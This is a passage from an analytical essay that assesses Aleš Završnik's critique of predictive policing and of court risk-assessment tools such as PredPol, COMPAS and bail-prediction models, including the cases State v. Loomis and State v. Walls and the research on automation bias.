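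The trial's results are good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests much more skewed than analysts' maps did. They do not establish that either set of maps was fair, because both could have sent officers to the same over-policed streets. The trial also could not detect a slow feedback loop, because the two methods alternated by day in the same divisions and each forecast could draw on records from both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure stops and searches, and that pessimism may be justified if police apply the method to offences that officers can choose whether to pursue. Two of the three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, were also co-founders and directors of PredPol.

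The trial and the Oakland study conflict less than they seem to, because the trial concerned property crimes, which victims mostly report, while the Oakland study concerned drug offences, which officers mostly discover. Završnik's vicious circle is much more plausible for offences that officers discover, but he does not distinguish between the two kinds.

### Evidence from four European countries

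Ferris and Lyall provide the most recent field evidence, drawn from research by partner groups in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain in 2023 and 2024. The researchers interviewed police officials, developers and people affected by the systems, and filed freedom of information requests, many of which the authorities refused or ignored. They identified at least nine systems for predicting crime hot spots. Police have since dropped some of them, including PAVED, and the number of German states using such software has fallen from six to three.

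The report notes that police in Berlin may check people's identity without concrete suspicion in places they have classified as "affected by crime". According to one French source, gendarmes used PAVED's hot spots to persuade prosecutors to authorise identity and vehicle checks. A forecast about a place can therefore lower the legal threshold for stopping anyone there, which makes maps more intrusive than they first appear.

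A residents' group in Berlin told the researchers that checks in one such area fell almost entirely on Black people and other minorities. The testimony is credible, but the report does not compare the people checked with the people who use the area, or the hot spots with an independent measure of crime. It documents unequal treatment and some very questionable inputs without measuring how much the software added to what officers were already doing.

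### What street-crime data leave out

Završnik's Strasbourg slides list under-policing beside over-policing and apply both terms to areas and to types of crime. In 2020 he called under-policing "even more critical". Software that learns from street crime directs officers to more street crime, while financial offences and other white-collar crime are overlooked. He gives the example of hedge funds that traded in sub-prime mortgages. Their conduct destroyed many families' savings, but people came to regard it as bad luck.

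He also argues that this breaches the principle of legality, in the sense that prosecutors must pursue every offence. But that duty applies to offences the authorities have grounds to suspect. It does not govern where police look for others, a choice they have always had to make, even without software.

Završnik's own 2017 article contains a good counterexample. He reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission uses predictive analysis to search investment advisers' data for warning signs, so that its inspectors know where to look before they arrive. They can now examine several years of complete records instead of sampling random days or months. He calls such analysis especially suitable for financial crime. Agencies can evidently aim prediction at wealthy offenders if they have the data and want to use it. His argument then holds only as a complaint about priorities, that police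 departments buy software to direct patrols, which do not find fraud.

Over-policing and under-policing can also occur in the same place. Semsar and colleagues describe protests in Baltimore after Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died from injuries he suffered in police custody in 2015. Residents objected to heavy surveillance and wrongful arrests, and also to slow responses when they called for help. A forecast that counts only patrols would miss the slow responses.

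### Faces and convictions

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang used photographs of 1,856 people, about half of whom had criminal convictions, to build a program that sorted the faces of convicted people from the rest. They reported that three features predicted "criminality": the curve of the lips, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and an angle between the nose and the mouth. Završnik compared the study to the work of Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century criminologist who thought he could recognise born criminals by their bodies. A year later Završnik called it "algorithmic phrenology".

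The basic error is using convictions to label people as criminals. A conviction records that police caught someone, a prosecutor brought charges and a court found guilt. A program trained on convictions learns about all of those decisions, and it will count an undetected fraudster as innocent. The photographs may have added a cruder error. "Physiognomy's New Clothes" (2017), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov, suggested that the program might simply have detected that the unconvicted people were smiling more often.

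Wu and Zhang later agreed that "criminality" belonged in quotation marks and admitted that taking convictions at face value had been "a serious oversight on our part". Risk assessment tools usually have a milder version of the same flaw, because they count a new arrest as a new offence.

### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

This problem lies behind the best-known dispute about bias in criminal justice software. COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment tool that courts in several American states use. In "Machine Bias" (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend,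 the tool had rated 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk, against 28 per cent of Black defendants. (Ugwudike gives the figure of 48 per cent as the false positive rate for Black people, which appears to be a slip.)

The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool was fair because people with the same score reoffended at similar rates in both groups. ProPublica's own figures largely support the claim about rates. Among those with medium or high scores, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

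Both sides had their numbers right. Alexandra Chouldechova proved that an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both standards when the groups have different base rates, meaning different proportions of people who reoffend. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result. An invented example shows why:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
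| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 17% |

The tool flags 60 per cent of reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. Yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as such a person in the other group. To equalise that risk, the designers would have to accept flags that are correct more often in one group than in the other, or a tool that flags a smaller share of reoffenders in one group.

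Ugwudike treats Northpointe's standard as technical accuracy and equal error rates as the standard of social justice. This is too simple, since both are statistical measures and both involve a moral choice. Her stronger point is that COMPAS's base rates come from arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates between the groups results from policing, and Northpointe's evidence of fairness would be distorted too. The mathematical proof assumes the base rates, so it cannot establish whether they are true.

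### Repair the tools or change the system?

Some researchers respond to these findings by correcting the tools. Ensign and colleagues adjust the incoming data, Skeem and Lowenkamp adjust for race, and Semsar and colleagues want cities to run simulations with residents before they buy a system. These proposals have the advantage of being testable.

Ugwudike calls an approach that stops there "tech-reformism". She argues that the people who design and buy the tools choose the data and the definition of fairness, while the people affected by the tools' errors have no say. She wants binding legal standards, independent audits of the tools' social effects, and a role for disadvantaged groups in designing them. Until biased arrests and prosecutions stop, she would consider removing data on criminal history, education and employment from the tools.

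That last proposal would have drawbacks, because a tool without those variables would rely heavily on age and sex, and judges would still see the criminal record and might give it more weight than the tool did. Her other proposals fit quite well with technical repair, since auditors need error rates and legislators need to know which correction works.

In his slides, Završnik asks whether "de-biasing" is possible and whether it is desired. He mentions only the nature of language under the first question and leaves the second unanswered. His 2017 article suggests a reason for doubt. A legal case can always contain a new circumstance that changes the outcome, and Završnik argues that only a person can recognise it as new, so a program that learns from past cases will always lag behind. On this view, even a tool with perfectly balanced errors would judge people by how others like them had behaved.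 His conclusion is therefore close to Ugwudike's, but she objects mainly to unjust tools, and his objection would apply to a fair one as well.

Yet the same article asks for transparent algorithms and for citizens who can criticise and change the code, measures meant to repair these systems. They would work well against PAVED, because anyone who read its list of variables would have found nationality on it. They would do much less about a feedback loop, because faultless code can still use flawed records.

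## Risk scores and the individual case in court

No matter how good its data is, a risk score measures how often people with similar records reoffended or missed court. Završnik sees this as continuing the shift from narrative to database, because the court considers the defendant's place in a group instead of the story of the case.

Završnik's postcode example, in which even a crime rate of 80 per cent proves nothing about one resident, is a good argument against using risk scores to prove guilt, but a much weaker one against using them to forecast behaviour. A trial court has to decide whether the defendant committed a particular act, and it could not convict a resident on the neighbourhood's crime rate. A judge deciding bail has to estimate what the defendant will do. A judge who releases a man because he has a job and a family is also relying on how people with jobs and families usually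 behave.

### The fact the model lacks

Završnik's better argument is that a program trained on past cases cannot recognise new circumstances. Supporters of machine learning reply that the software will learn from each such case. Završnik answers that the next case may depend on yet another new circumstance, so the model lags behind "ad infinitum".

Psychologists know a version of this problem as the broken-leg case. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl imagined a formula that reliably predicts a man's trips to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But in a 1989 review of the research, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians free to override a formula saw too many exceptions, and that more of their corrections were wrong than right. Završnik's argument shows that a court needs the power to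 depart from a score, but not that judges who use this power will do better.

The philosopher Renée Jorgensen (2021) argues in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that harming someone based on a prediction is morally justified only if confidence in the prediction is both high and resilient, meaning that further information would be unlikely to overturn it. The greater the harm, the more resilient the confidence must be. A bare statistic lacks this resilience because a missing fact about the person may change the estimate completely. This weakness matters far more when a court uses the score to jail someone than when it uses the score to decide who gets a reminder of a hearing date.

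### The bail study

Završnik's main example of a successful court algorithm comes from a study of American bail decisions, but his account of the data comes from an early stage of the research. In 2017 he relied on an article by one of the researchers, Jure Leskovec, which described 360,000 cases from Kentucky and a million federal ones. His 2020 total of 1.36 million cases is probably the sum of the two. The model used 40 features of each case, such as the defendant's age at first arrest, the seriousness of the charge and previous convictions. Kentucky judges released 73 per cent of defendants, and 17 per cent of those released reoffended or avoided trial. The model did better than the judges at every rate of release.

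*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) mainly uses data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required the city's judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. In the researchers' simulations, a model that released defendants in order of predicted risk cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing failures to appear. In the actual cases, judges released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released then missed court.

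Završnik objects that the data have selective labels. Researchers see outcomes only for defendants whom a judge released, so they cannot know whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty of their study and partly address it by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. They can do this because New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, which gives each judge a similar mix of defendants.

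In an invented example, two judges each receive 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 150 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 miss court. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 and count the 100 that the model ranks as riskiest as jailed. Because all 900 were in fact released, the researchers know who missed court and don't have to guess anyone's behaviour. If 60 of those 100 missed court, 90 failures remain among the other 800. That is 30 fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people jailed.

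This answers Završnik only on which additional defendants a lenient judge should have jailed. It cannot show how the defendants whom even lenient judges jailed would have behaved if released. The paper's largest gains come from reordering the whole caseload, so they depend on an estimate of that behaviour, which the researchers based on released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed some defendants because of something they saw in court that was not in the file, the estimate is too favourable to the model. The researchers found that moderate hidden differences of this kind would not remove the gains.

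They also tested whether what judges see beyond the file improves their decisions. They built another model, which predicted from the recorded features what a judge would normally decide. Following these predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions did, so on average, whatever moved judges away from their usual practice made their decisions worse. This is strong evidence against the "ad infinitum" argument as a claim about results, though in a few cases the judge may have noticed a real broken leg.

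Završnik also objects that preventing crime is only one goal of criminal justice, and that a fair procedure matters equally. The researchers accept that judges may have wider aims, and they tested some of them. Their model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities in jailing. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist, later asked whether judges' own preferences or private information could explain their apparent errors. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20 per cent of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The estimate doesn't show how well the other judges predict. Neither study can test whether a defendant had a fair chance to respond to the forecast, a question that reached the courts in Wisconsin and Kansas.

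### Loomis and Walls

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment.

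Završnik mistakenly writes that the court refused Loomis parole, which makes his argument look weaker than it is. A parole board decides how much of an existing sentence a prisoner will serve in custody, but the judge in Loomis's case was choosing the punishment itself. Završnik, Briški and Plesničar (2024) again describe COMPAS as a tool for predicting reoffending by parolees, although the fairness dispute they discuss concerned people whom police had recently arrested.

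In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, and that a score based on group data violated his right to an individualised sentence. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected both arguments because he could check his own answers and the public records that went into the score, and because the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that every report containing a score must carry warnings. One warning is that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. This is almost exactly Završnik's postcode argument, and he could have quoted the warning in support of it.

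The limits are hard to apply because the same judgment lets a judge use the score to consider whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. If the judge decides the offender cannot, the usual alternative is prison, so the score influences a decision for which the court had prohibited its use. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

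*State v. Walls* (2017) concerned a different tool, the LSI-R, which a Kansas court had used to set the conditions of John Walls's probation. Walls had seen only a summary of his results. The Kansas Court of Appeals held that he was entitled to the complete assessment, because without it he could not challenge information the lower court had relied on.

The rulings in Walls and Loomis are compatible, although Završnik calls them opposites. Neither court ordered anyone to reveal a secret formula. Walls wanted to see his own answers and how the assessor had scored them, while Loomis already had his answers and wanted to know how the software weighed them. The assessor scores the LSI-R by adding up the points for its 54 items, so a defendant who sees the completed form can reconstruct the score. With COMPAS, the same disclosure leaves the formula hidden.

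### How far judges follow the score

Završnik mainly criticizes the Wisconsin court for ignoring automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when there is reason to doubt it. The court relied on the judge's freedom to disagree with the score, but Završnik replies that people find it extremely burdensome to reject a sophisticated tool's recommendation. One of the two works he cites for this, by the engineer Mary Cummings, is about decisions under severe time pressure. Sentencing judges have more time, so evidence from the courts is more useful.

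Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithmic recommendation in only some cases. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent. This effect came from the recommendation itself, beyond the information in the prediction, though judges differed in how far they complied. The effect also worked in the defendants' favour, which Završnik's account of automation bias does not lead a reader to expect.

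The results fit the explanation that the recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime, and Albright doubts that judges simply trusted the machine. Završnik made a similar point in 2017, when he cited Harcourt for the finding that judges like such systems because these spread responsibility for decisions. This earlier explanation fits the new evidence better than the psychological one he used in 2020. It also suggests a different remedy, because training judges to be sceptical will not help much if they are mainly worried about blame.

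Evidence from sentencing is closer to Loomis's situation. In "Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans" (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined Virginia, where judges receive risk scores for some offenders. The scores changed sentences, but judges often departed from them, particularly by being lenient with young offenders whom the tool rated as high-risk because of their age. The judges evidently still thought that youth made an offender less blameworthy, even though it made him statistically more dangerous. Završnik is therefore right that a score is more than neutral information, but judges who receive one still exercise their own judgment.

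### Examining a tool like a witness

Završnik's most original legal proposal is that a defendant should be able to examine the data behind a risk score and the rules that produce it. He bases this on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives a defendant the right to examine witnesses. The European Court of Human Rights interprets "witness" broadly to include experts, and it has extended the protection to documents and computer files. Završnik's earlier slides listed Loomis under the right to cross-examine.

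Završnik compares an opaque tool with an anonymous or absent witness. The Strasbourg court once held that a conviction was unfair if it rested solely or decisively on a statement that the defendant could not contest. It relaxed this rule in *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011). A court may now rely on such a statement if there is a good reason for the witness's absence and if other safeguards make up for the disadvantage to the defence. If the same test applied to software, the prosecutor would have to explain why the court needs a secret tool when it could use an open one.

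Jorgensen notes that COMPAS uses up to 137 features and is right about two-thirds of the time, and cites Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who reached similar accuracy using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. The Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool that Završnik calls the Arnold Foundation algorithm, uses nine factors, and its makers publish the weights. Završnik was describing complex neural networks when he wrote in 2020 that transparency is for now "not much more than an illusion". Few courts have used such networks for risk scores, and the secrecy in Loomis protected a company's product.

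Završnik's analogy between a risk score and an anonymous witness fits his own examples imperfectly. He writes of a score that forms the basis of a conviction, but the courts in those examples used scores for bail, sentencing or probation. Article 6 covers sentencing, so it would have helped someone in Loomis's position. It generally does not cover how the state carries out a sentence, though Završnik wants to extend the right to that stage too. Detention before trial falls mainly under Article 5, which has its own rules on access to the evidence. An expert is also a better comparison than an anonymous witness, because the defence needs to question the tool's method, and most defendants would need their own expert to do that.

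### Two errors about automation

Besides its mistake about active learning, the 2020 article says that neural networks "do not demand labelled samples" and can learn on their own what a cat looks like. Some networks learn patterns from unlabelled data, but a tool that predicts missed hearings needs past cases labelled with whether the person appeared. *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* (2024) confirms that systems for predicting legal outcomes rely mainly on human-annotated examples. Završnik's own objection about selective labels also depends on the model needing labels.

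Završnik also makes a legal error when he concludes that under the European Union's Law Enforcement Directive, judicial decisions made entirely by an algorithm "can never be legal". Article 11 of the directive forbids such decisions unless European or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. Završnik states this exception himself in the sentence before his conclusion. A stronger basis for that conclusion would be the right to an independent and impartial tribunal, if that means a tribunal of people.

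The question is still mostly hypothetical. Završnik's example of a robot judge was an Estonian project for small civil claims, which allowed an appeal to a human judge. In 2022 Estonia's justice ministry denied that it was developing a robot judge.

### Fair burdens and human discretion

Judges also put people into groups, and less consistently than software does. The bail study's method works only because some New York judges are much stricter than others with similar defendants. A defendant's liberty can thus depend on which judge is sitting that day, so judges' decisions are hardly individualised either.

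Jorgensen offers a way out of the choice between groups and individuals. She points out that a detailed model may treat people in a more personalised way than a judge with a few broad categories, so personal treatment cannot be what the right protects. She reinterprets it as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. The fact that other people commit crimes does not justify placing extra costs on someone who merely resembles them. Courts may use statistics, but only under three conditions:

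- People must be able to control the factors that count against them.
- They must know which factors count.
- Any burden they cannot avoid must bring a greater benefit to the same people who bear it.

Few current tools would meet Jorgensen's conditions. The University of Melbourne's *Algorithms that predict crime are watching* lists "criminal friends", financial problems and life in a high-crime neighbourhood among the facts used in prisoners' risk scores. Many people cannot choose their neighbourhood, and nobody can choose their age, which is one of the best predictors. A tool that met Jorgensen's conditions would probably be less accurate. She accepts this, and concludes that her test rules out the most common uses of prediction in bail and street crime but might allow its use against white-collar crime.

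Her practical conclusions are therefore close to Završnik's, but her principle has the advantage of also covering unfair decisions made by people. She uses it to condemn cash bail. A judge may listen carefully to every defendant's story and still set bail that some of them cannot pay. In the United States, people who stay in jail because they cannot pay for a bail bond have a median income of about $15,000 a year.

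Završnik defends human discretion by drawing on Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which examines automated welfare systems in the United States. Officials hoped that removing caseworkers' discretion would end discrimination. Eubanks found that it also prevented caseworkers from bending a rule when a family's circumstances called for it. Završnik adds the example of mandatory minimum sentences, which some civil rights activists supported because they distrusted judges, but which filled the prisons.

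Završnik's sentencing example supports his argument less than he thinks. Mandatory minimums bind the judge and give more power to the prosecutor, who chooses the charge, while a risk score is usually only advisory. He also follows Eubanks in saying that racial disparity in American criminal justice has worsened over thirty years, but the gap between Black and white imprisonment rates, at least, has narrowed considerably since 2000.

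Završnik admits that discretion carries bias. He calls its removal a double-edged sword, and cites the sociologist Sherry Turkle for the view that disadvantaged African Americans would choose a computer over a human judge if they thought the courts discriminated against them. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) provides some evidence of such discrimination. Two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City remained after the researchers accounted for differences in the risk of misconduct. In 2024 Završnik and colleagues wrote that there is "no bias-free bonanza" in human or AI-assisted decisions, and that software could expose differences between courts and help judges reflect on their own rulings. This use of prediction is compatible with his critique because the software examines judges rather than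 defendants.

### Remedies in principle and in Slovenian courts

Završnik wants courts to use tools that outsiders can inspect and whose results defendants can contest. He also asks for an impact assessment before a system is used, and for a person to make the final decision. He argues that a judge's intuition, the "sense of law", should take precedence over the algorithm. By his own reasoning, this last safeguard is the weakest, because the judge in Loomis was free to reject the score and Završnik complained that this freedom made little difference. An impact assessment would have been more useful, since Wisconsin had not yet tested COMPAS on its own population.

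The Council of Europe charter of 2018, which he helped to prepare, sets out similar ideas as five principles: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and user control. Under the last principle, judges should be able to review the data behind a result and depart from that result because of the specific features of a case. An appendix ranks possible uses of AI in courts and puts profiling individuals in criminal cases among those that call for "the most extreme reservations". The charter is not binding, so a defendant cannot rely on it as Walls relied on his constitutional right to due process.

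Slovenian courts are far from facing such problems. In 2023 Završnik and colleagues interviewed 85 people in 14 focus groups and 19 individual interviews, including junior judges, prosecutors, attorneys, court staff, and people with disabilities. Talk of AI was "largely hypothetical". Participants described computers too old to open attachments, judges who could not write emails, and a colleague who had bought his own software for reading case files. The Supreme Court commissioned the project and helped form the groups. There was no group of defendants, so the study offers little evidence of how people facing punishment experience these changes.

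A finding about court recording in Slovenia complicates Završnik's old theme of a passage from narrative to database. Slovenian judges used to summarise each statement aloud for a typist, which shortened the witness's story and could distort it. Many courts now record hearings and transcribe them in full, which preserves more of the narrative than the judge's summary did. Some of the lawyers who have to read the transcripts would prefer shorter ones. A junior judge complained of transcripts that ran to 100 pages where dictation would have produced five, and a prosecutor described searching through 200 pages for a single sentence.
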